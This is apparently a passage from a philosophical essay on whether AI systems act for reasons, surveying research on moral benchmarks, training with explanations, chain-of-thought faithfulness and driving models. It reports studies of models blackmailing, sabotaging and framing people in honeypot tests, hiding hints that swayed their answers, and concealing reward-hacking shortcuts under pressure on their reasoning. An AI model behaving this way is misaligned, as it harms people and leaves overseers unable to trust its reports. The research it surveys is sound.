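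Wording can also change moral advice. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show this bias more strongly than people do. They also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. A care robot with this tendency might answer "no" both when a nurse asks whether to wake the patient and when she asks whether to let the patient sleep.

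More recent models still change their verdicts for poor reasons. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) measured how often nine models reversed a moral verdict when only the language of the story changed. On stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the rate was 12.2 percent for DeepSeek, 13.3 percent for Claude and 28.0 percent for Ernie. Language is an imperfect control, since a story in Chinese may suggest different customs from the same story in English. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant emotional material also shifted the probability of an action in ambiguous cases, by an average of 10 to 21 percent depending on the model. When the models judged other people's conduct, the average shift ranged from 6 to 48 percent.

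The shifts in ambiguous cases are not very alarming, because a small influence can change the verdict of an agent whose reasons are evenly balanced. The large shifts in some models' judgements of other people are harder to excuse. But all these figures cover only control pairs, and they need to be compared with how often a model's verdict changes in minimal pairs. A reversal rate of 13 percent in control pairs would matter little if the verdict changed in 80 percent of minimal pairs, but it would be a serious fault if the verdict changed in only 20 percent of them.

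### Picking out what matters

Writers of ethical test cases usually leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather, and use words like "steal" that show what is at stake. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) examined whether this help makes language models look better than they are. Six models and a group of ordinary people read 12 published cases. They were asked to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models beat the humans at identifying relevant features, and no model did worse than the humans on any task.

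The researchers then wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the humans at identifying relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well.

The size of the reversal is easier to judge from the statistics. Each system received a score β, with the human answers fixed at zero, and the chance that a judge preferred the system's answer to the human one is

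P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's score of 0.33 at identifying features in the published cases corresponds to a 58 percent chance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of −0.35 in the new cases corresponds to 41 percent. The models did worse in the new cases, but not drastically. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers used the best human answer for each case but each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that the judges were partly responding to something other than moral skill.

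*MoReBench* (2025) uses expert criteria instead of comparisons. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a language model checks which of them a response meets. The researchers applied the criteria to the reasoning that models write before they answer:

| Model | Criteria met for identifying considerations | Criteria met for integrating them |
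|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 55.9% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% |

All 14 models in the study did worse at integrating considerations than at identifying them, which suggests that weighing reasons is harder for them than noticing reasons. Their low overall scores are less informative, partly because companies often release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which leave things out. Good answers can also score low. When experts wrote careful arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, their good answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

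In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They gave newer models the experts' task of writing the criteria. GPT-5.4's lists included 88 percent of the experts' considerations, and Claude Opus 4.6's included 89 percent. The same models had scored 68 and 71 percent in open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After language models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

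This is good evidence that the models know what is generally relevant to a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can tell what matters most, since a long list can include the decisive consideration without singling it out. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81 percent of the experts' considerations by the same method. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the easier criteria barely distinguish a weak model from a strong one. Zhu and Lazar accept that models may still fail in messier settings, where nobody has laid out the dilemma for them.

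They also leave open whether the models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Julia Haas and colleagues raised this problem in a 2026 *Nature* article. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they distinguish moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, or producing them for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they also stress that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Well-made minimal pairs help with both problems. If a model has only memorised a good answer to one dilemma, there is no particular reason to expect the answer to change when one fact does. Researchers can also vary several facts at once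 to see how they interact.

### When norms conflict

Sekatskaya thinks that models have to weigh considerations when helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that the usual training gives models only shallow dispositions. Reward training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, but only for requests similar to those in training. When a new request sets two norms against each other, the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates most strongly, without deliberating about which norm should prevail.

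Millière contrasts this with an employee who gets an urgent call from someone claiming to be a colleague and asking for access to a confidential system. The employee wants to help, but can stop to ask what would happen if the caller were lying, and whether there is a safer way to meet the deadline. Millière grants that people often fail to do this under stress or time pressure, but claims that they have a capacity for deliberation that can override their first response. His argument resembles Raz's distinction between having rational powers and exercising them well.

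According to Millière, an agent that genuinely deliberates about norms must at least detect conflicts between them even in unfamiliar situations, judge how relevant and strong each norm is, resolve the conflict by weighing them in a principled way, and act accordingly. He finds that models trained to reason in writing still fall short. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote down a safety concern and then gave an answer that ignored it, so the concern seemed to have little effect on what the model did.

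These failures show that the models resolve some conflicts badly, but they do not quite show that the models weigh nothing, because a person who gives too much weight to being helpful also fails. To tell bad weighing from none, researchers could keep the wording of a request fixed and vary only what is at stake. A model that became more cautious as the possible harm grew would be weighing that harm, even if too lightly.

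The instructions may also be partly to blame. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that set the principles in developers' guidelines against each other. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI ranked the principles differently. The researchers also found thousands of cases in which the guidelines contradicted themselves or allowed more than one interpretation. To follow such guidelines consistently, a model needs some idea of what they are for.

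### Explaining the rules to the model

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tries to supply that idea. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and is used in its training. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions and explains the reasons for them, in the hope that Claude will understand and ideally agree.

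Askell and colleagues give two main arguments for this policy. They think Claude is capable enough to use its judgement, as an experienced professional would, and they expect unexplained rules to generalise badly. If developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotional topics, even when this would not help the user, the model might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself at the user's expense, and behave that way elsewhere. They add that values imposed from outside are likely to be "brittle", since they can crack under pressure or be rationalised away.

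However, the constitution asks Claude to keep to the prohibitions, and not to undermine human oversight, even if an argument has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. Anthropic wants Claude to understand these rules, but to follow them whether or not it accepts the explanation. Anthropic admits that this is uncomfortable, and compares it to keeping a promise after circumstances have changed.

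*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that norms exclude some reasons altogether, which simple weighing misses. If a norm forbids an agent to disclose confidential information, the deal that disclosure would secure cannot justify breaking the norm. The paper argues that the usual training turns a norm into a penalty, which a large enough gain can always outweigh. It concedes that this part of the argument does not apply to training on documents that explain norms, because such training does not penalize violations. But it objects that the documents are no better a guide to what a model will do when nobody would notice a violation.

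### Training with and without reasons

Whether explanations make a difference is partly an empirical question, and Anthropic's researchers have tested it. They had earlier found that language models, including Claude, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email, which reveals that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair, so the model can blackmail him. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model an unethical way to achieve its goal.

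*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. The researchers tracked its average rate of harmful behaviour in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Without further training, the rate was 22 percent.

The researchers tried to fix this by training the model on examples of good behaviour. They generated dilemmas much like the honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant passed up the harmful option. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

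The researchers then generated new responses by giving the assistant extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty and to stay within established norms. They trained the model on these responses with the instructions removed. The assistant again avoided the harmful option in these transcripts, but it more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just continuing its task. Training on the best set of responses reduced the rate to 3 percent. Results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

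The third kind of training data looked quite unlike the tests. A user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot dilemmas:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Harmful behaviour |
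|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant passes up the harmful option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also discusses the ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More dilemmas with discussion of the ethics | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The drop from 15 to 3 percent is the most useful comparison because the assistant makes the same basic choice in both sets of transcripts. But the two sets differ in more than the presence of reasons. The best instructions also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so its responses probably expressed those values more often. Claude also rewrote each answer in the advice data with the relevant part of the constitution available, and without this step the rate was 19 percent. Ordinary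 advice usually contains reasons, so the quality of the reasons, or at least of the text, seems to matter.

A related method teaches the reasons before the behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took networks that had learned only to predict text and trained them on invented documents about a model's guidelines and the reasons for them. They then trained the networks on examples of good behaviour.

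In the first demonstration of the effect, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B learned the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions. Since the cheese examples were identical, the explanations must have determined what each copy learned from them.

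The researchers then used the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's honeypots. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 percent. With enough of these examples, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

Another experiment compared explaining rules with adding more rules, using three sets of guidelines with the same five core rules. The first set contained only those rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules instead, matching the second in length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B,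 policy misuse fell from 20 percent with bare rules to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

### A grasp of reasons or richer data

One interpretation of these results is that the models came to understand why the harmful actions are wrong. This would explain why advice to users improved the model's own conduct, since the same considerations apply to both. It would also explain why explanations prevented policy misuse better than subrules of the same length, because someone who knows a rule's purpose is less likely to twist it to justify harm.

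Alternatively, explanations may simply be more informative training data. Ten thousand transcripts in which an assistant declines to blackmail anyone are compatible with many lessons, including "never use personal information", "do nothing unusual" and "finish the task". Discussing the ethics makes clear which lesson the trainers intended. The network might then behave correctly in more situations because it can better predict what the assistant would do, without treating anything as a reason.

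Several of Anthropic's own findings fit this alternative. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is a failed control pair, because the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. It suggests that earlier training had attached good behaviour to a character. Kutasov and colleagues also improved results on the honeypots by adding descriptions of tools that the tasks never required to other training tasks, which made the data more varied but added no reasons.

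Google DeepMind's interpretability team had mixed results when they tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Their *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that training on example conversations carried over to unfamiliar tests. Training on documents helped on most tests but was hard to get right, and early versions of the model could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them. In one early attempt, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Every example was sensible, but the model picked up the behaviour without the reason for it and asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

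Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report the toughest tests in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models choose which ship to send on a trading run. A charter sets out principles for the choice, and these sometimes conflict with maximising profit. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the examples (2 percent) instead showed dispatchers choosing profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

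This looks like a very weak grasp of the charter, though there is a more charitable explanation. Only the 164 exceptions, about 2 percent of the examples, showed which aim should take priority. A new employee might also conclude from such exceptions that the company no longer cares about its charter. However, an employee who had understood and accepted the charter's purpose would probably hesitate or object.

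Baines and colleagues also varied the price of obeying the charter. Without the conflicting examples, the model kept choosing the charter's ship even as its price rose, which is how a norm that excludes profit as a justification should work. After the 2 percent of conflicting examples, the model chose that ship less and less often as the price rose, as *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* would predict of a norm that has become a cost.

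Transfer to new rules was weak as well. The documents covered seven clauses of the charter, but the later examples demonstrated only five. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19 to 53 percent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 percent. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without demonstrating them. The researchers caution that companies may use better methods, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that an explanation alone lets a model work out what to do.

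The two interpretations are closer than they appear, because explanations also help people by telling them which lesson to draw from examples. A model that grasps the reason follows it even when the familiar examples suggest a different action. Most tests so far cannot show whether a model does this. A honeypot test counts harmful actions, so a model that had only become more cautious in general would also do well.

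A better test would remove the reason and keep everything else the same. Suppose developers train the care robot to delay medication after a bad night, explaining that patients need the sleep. They then test it on a patient who slept badly but has to be awake at seven to see the surgeon. Waiting would gain her no sleep, so a robot that grasped the reason would bring the drug on time. Another patient slept soundly until a scan at five and has just dozed off again. The robot should let him sleep, although no note mentions a bad night. If the explanation only strengthened the link between bad nights and waiting, the robot would get both cases wrong.

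Developers could also train a second robot on the same examples with an equally long but bad explanation, such as that it should wait after a bad night because the note is on yellow paper. The cheese experiment shows that a model will generalise from whichever explanation it reads, but both of those explanations made some sense. If the second robot took up its explanation just as readily, and began to delay medication for every patient with a yellow note, then the explanations would be changing the robots' behaviour without either robot assessing whether the reason was good. The strongest evidence for a grasp of reasons would be a robot that learned from the good explanation, resisted the bad one, and showed higher net sensitivity on cases that neither explanation mentioned.

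## Whether the reason given is the reason acted on

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. Honesty supports this policy, but so does self-interest, because cheating loses customers. A shopkeeper who keeps his prices fair only to protect his trade does what honesty requires without acting from honesty. Watching him serve customers won't reveal his motive. Asking him may not help either, since a reputation for honesty is good for trade.

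A care robot could likewise delay a tired patient's medication because its battery was low, but give her poor sleep as the reason in its log. With a robot, unlike the shopkeeper, researchers can rerun the same morning with one fact changed, rewrite its reasoning halfway through, or alter the activity inside its network.

### Reasons why and reasons for which

There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, but Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, asks whether there are also reasons for which it acts. The first kind are explanatory reasons and the second are motivating reasons. Oversleeping can explain why I missed a lecture, but it is a reason for which I act only if I do something because of it, such as seeing a doctor. A robot's program is what Sandis calls the structuring cause, which sets the robot up to respond in a certain way, and something in its surroundings is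 the triggering cause, which sets off the response. An engineer could know both causes fully and still wonder whether the robot acted on a consideration that it took to favour the action.

An agent acts on a consideration only if it moves them, but Davidson showed that this is not enough. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His wish and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right kind of chain is.

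One later proposal is that when someone acts for a reason, the details of the action depend on the details of the reason. If a clamp had held the rope, a climber who meant to drop his partner would have opened the clamp. A nervous climber's hands would still have loosened, even though this would have achieved nothing. The robot that froze at the patient's door because of a fault is like the nervous climber. Even if the note had recommended only another half hour of sleep, the robot would have stood there until somebody restarted it.

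### How to test an explanation

This suggests a test. The reason an agent gives is the one it acted on only if removing or altering that reason changes the act in the way the explanation implies. If the care robot waited because of the patient's bad night, it should go in at seven when she has slept well, and at half past seven when she needs only another half hour. The first part of the test is a minimal pair, and it compares two probabilities:

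effect of the reason = P(wait | bad night) − P(wait | good night)

If a robot waits on 90 percent of mornings after a bad night and on 88 percent after a good one, the bad night changes its probability of waiting by only 0.02. A log entry giving the bad night as its reason for waiting would be misleading, however sensible it sounded.

Backup reasons complicate the test. A shopkeeper might keep his prices fair out of honesty, but do so for the sake of trade if he stopped caring about honesty. Removing his honesty would then leave his prices unchanged, although honesty was his reason. An experimenter therefore has to remove the backup too, for example by testing the robot with a full battery. The second part of the test, altering the reason, is needed because the nervous climber passes the first part, since he would have held on if he had not wished to drop his partner.

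Researchers apply the test to language models in three ways:

- They insert a hint into a question. If it changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.
- They edit the written reasoning and let the model continue from the edited version. If the answer stays the same, that part of the text was probably not steering it.
- They alter the network's internal activity and watch what happens to both the reasoning and the answer.

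Written reasoning is faithful when it reports the considerations that determined the answer or action. It can be faithful without having influenced either. A nurse who acts first and explains later may report her reasons accurately, although her explanation did not cause the action. Editing the text can therefore show that an explanation did not steer the action, but to find out whether the explanation is true, researchers have to change the facts it mentions and see whether the action changes.

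### Hints that go unmentioned

Most recent work on hints builds on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

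Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, which always pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of text, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. It did so in 69.7 percent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also made a large difference:

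| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 percent of cases in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of scoring the same answers, which counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement, raised the overall rate to 82.6 percent and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but it often did not present the professor's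 opinion as the reason for the answer.

Young also searched for key words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. On average, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but some of it may arise because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning.

An explanation can also cite a consideration that made little difference. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to check safety evidence before deploying a system, for instance in a hospital. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. If every undetected problem caused a failure and every detected one led the model to cancel, then:

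expected gain from checking = 150p − c

Here p is the probability of a problem and c is the cost of checking, which was usually 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. When p is 10 percent, checking is worth at most 15 points, so a model that maximised its points would check only when c was 0 or 10. When p is 70 percent, it would check at all four costs. Raising p from 10 to 70 percent increased the rate of checking by only 13 to 21 percentage points in three of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 checked nearly every time regardless.

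The models' explanations were overwhelmingly about expected value, but their decisions depended much more on how serious a problem would be, which had no effect on the points. OpenAI's o3 checked 15 percent of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89 percent when it was high. Possible harm to patients is a good reason to check, and explanations about expected value can include it, but the models gave probability a much larger role in their explanations than it had in their decisions.

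### Answers formed before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked inside five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and wrote out their reasoning first. The activity in a network at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded it just before the reasoning began and calculated a direction, w:

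w = average activity before "yes" answers − average activity before "no" answers

The researchers then scored new questions by how closely the model's activity pointed in this direction. On most tasks, a randomly chosen question that the model went on to answer "yes" scored higher than a randomly chosen "no" question more than 90 percent of the time. The model had therefore largely formed its answer before writing any reasons.

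The researchers also added multiples of w to the model's activity, or subtracted them, while it was writing, which could flip more than half of the answers. Equally large changes in random directions flipped fewer, though not a negligible number. After a flip, some models invented false premises that supported the new answer. Others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The second pattern suggests that the change acted on the answer directly, because an answer that came from the written reasoning would have followed from it.

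On logic puzzles, the early activity predicted the answers much less well, and writing out the reasoning helped more than on the other tasks. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4 percent of the puzzles right without written reasoning and 89.6 percent with it. So written reasoning seems to help a model reach an answer it cannot produce immediately. Even when the answer comes first, the explanation may be true, just as an experienced nurse can see at once that a patient needs a doctor and explain why afterwards.

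Editing a model's written reasoning also gives mixed results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) finds that inserting a single sentence recommending the model's second choice of action had less effect the further the reasoning had progressed. But in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model choosing actions in simulated household tasks followed an inserted bad argument 81.75 percent of the time.

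After training to judge which actions were better, the same model followed the bad argument only 28.25 percent of the time. Its own reasoning still mattered, because its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 80.75 percent without it. The trained model was probably better at rejecting bad reasons, as it should be, even when they appeared to be its own. A model that ignores an edit to its reasoning is therefore not necessarily unfaithful. A fairer test would insert reasons that the model has no grounds to reject.

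### Cars that explain themselves

Some driving models take in camera images and produce both a planned path and a short explanation of it. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran one of them, Alpamayo-R1, three times on each of 100 recorded scenes. In 37.9 percent of the cases where the model wrote that the car would stop, the car kept moving in the planned path, so the explanation could not be the right one for that path.

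Their main result, an "overall fidelity" of only 42.5 percent, is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because it averages how well the explanation matched the path and how well it matched the objects in the scene. An explanation that mentioned only the pedestrian who mattered would score lower for leaving out other relevant road users.

The researchers also blurred and partly covered the camera images. In 14.3 percent of 265 runs the path changed but the explanation did not, and in 83.4 percent both changed. They count the runs where both changed as faithful. But in 88 of the 100 scenes, the explanation also varied between runs when the scene was unaltered, so many of the changes in explanation may be due to chance.

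They also propose a mathematical criterion, I(R; T | X) ≈ 0, where R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the scene. It requires that once we know the scene, the reasoning adds almost no information about the trajectory. A model whose reasoning had nothing to do with its driving could also meet this criterion.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, include a control for changes in wording. They edited the explanations of four driving models and measured how far the path moved:

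effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

In one kind of edit, for example, "nudge left" because of a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. For the three models they tested on the same set of 349 scenes, the average movements along the path were:

| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
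|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA nearly always went to the side it had stated, but replacing its stated decision with a different one changed its path less than deleting the explanation. The scene probably shapes both the explanation and the path, so they can agree even if the explanation doesn't affect the path. The content of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations makes more difference to its path, yet it went to the stated side less than half the time. The figures show only how far the path moved, so the rewritten decisions may have affected its speed more than its direction.

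Bends in the road could explain some of the contradictions, because a car that nudges left on a bend may still end up on the right. But bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, so they probably don't explain why Alpamayo-1.5's typical "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart. Mayumu and colleagues reported perfect agreement for Alpamayo-R1's nudges, but their published criteria cover only stopping, slowing and turning.

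Manalu and colleagues then used image editing to remove the object that each explanation had cited and ran the models again. The new explanations consistently stopped citing the missing object, but the planned paths did not always match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first explained that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path as before.

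### Training that hides the reason

Reward training can teach a model shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model.

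During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, so the pressure probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

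If developers penalized a care robot whenever its log mentioned saving the battery, the robot might likewise learn to leave the battery out of the log while still delaying medication to save power.

Developers can also produce this effect without penalising mentions of shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model led models to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem. Keeping the written reasoning close to the original model's is probably an easy way to avoid that penalty. Young also reports that the models in Anthropic's 2025 study, when reward training taught them to exploit hints, mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

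### People invent reasons too

Before concluding that machines differ from us, we need to know how well people report their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had influenced them.

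In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph, and the participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

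Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often infer their reasons for doing something from shared theories about why anyone would do it. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. Language models have learned from human writing, which is full of these theories, so it is not surprising that they also produce plausible explanations that miss the real cause.

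Invented reasons can become real ones in both cases. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues found that people tricked into thinking they had chosen a face tended to prefer it later. The household-task model usually acted on an argument the experimenters had put into its reasoning.

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering seems to differ from people only in degree. People also give accurate reasons much of the time, especially when the real cause is obvious, and the models in Young's test acknowledged most of the hints that influenced them. Driving models are less like people. In some of them, one part of the system writes the explanation and another produces the path, and training may never connect the two properly. If a system's stated direction matches its path no better than chance, its explanation is more like a passenger's guess about where the driver will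 turn than a person's occasional mistake about their own motives.

### A false report or no reason at all

An agent that gives a false explanation may still have acted for a reason. If a nurse leaves a patient to sleep because she wants a coffee, but tells a colleague that the patient was tired, she misreports her reason. The shoppers, by contrast, had no reason to prefer the pair on the right, because it was identical to the others. Its position affected their choice without counting in its favour, and they invented a reason afterwards.

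The models that responded to the severity of a problem but wrote about its probability are more like the nurse. A model that takes shortcuts without mentioning them is probably like the nurse too. A shortcut works only if it exploits the way the developers calculate the score, and a model that finds new shortcuts on new tasks is responding to how the score is calculated, whether or not its reasoning mentions it. By contrast, when Cox and colleagues flipped a model's answer by changing its internal activity, the model invented premises to support the new answer, but it had no hidden reason for that answer.

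Unmentioned hints are harder to classify. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model might have relied on it as evidence and left it out of the explanation. But the opinion might also have made the answer more likely just by naming it. Young's results are only partial evidence about which happened. Moving the suggested answer to the top of the list, which is no reason to choose it, changed 186 answers, while the professor's opinion changed 2,034. The models were therefore responding to more than position, but the larger effect could still have come from naming the answer, which the reordering did not do.

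Researchers could separate the two explanations by attributing the same answer to a professor in one version of the question and to a coin toss in another. A model that treats the hint as evidence should give that answer far more often when it is attributed to the professor. If the model gives it equally often in both versions, the hint is only a cause of its answer, not a reason it failed to report.

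## Whose reasons they are: training, design and optimisation

Suppose tests show that the care robot let the patient sleep because she had had a bad night, and that its battery played no part. The concern for her sleep might still belong to the developers who rewarded it, just as the owner, not the dog, cares about road safety when the dog sits at the kerb. Some critics base this view on how training works, and others on the fact that machines are artefacts or on how machines came to have their values.

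### Boundaries without a price

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that systems built by optimisation cannot be governed by norms and so are not agents. Sarma starts by distinguishing rules from norms. A programmer can write a rule such as "do not print this word" into the software. A norm such as "do not assert anything without enough evidence" also covers situations that nobody has foreseen, and Sarma thinks that no finite list of rules can replace it.

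To be governed by norms, a system needs two capacities. Sarma calls the first incommensurability, which means keeping some boundaries out of every trade-off. A nurse who has it does not weigh the pros and cons of falsifying a chart, because she regards it as ruled out. The second is "apophatic responsiveness", the capacity to stop at once when something threatens such a boundary. Detecting the violation must itself trigger the stop, without a calculation that stopping is the better option. In Sarma's example, a plane's instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps computing a course from the bad readings, but the pilot breaks off because continuing would be impermissible.

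Sarma also argues that this alarm cannot depend on reasoning. Any finite system's attention and judgement sometimes fail, so it needs something to monitor them. A monitor that worked by reasoning would rely on the same capacity that may have failed, and would need another monitor to check it, and so on. The alarm must therefore work directly, as pain does when it makes us pull a hand away from a hot stove.

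The argument against trained systems then runs as follows:

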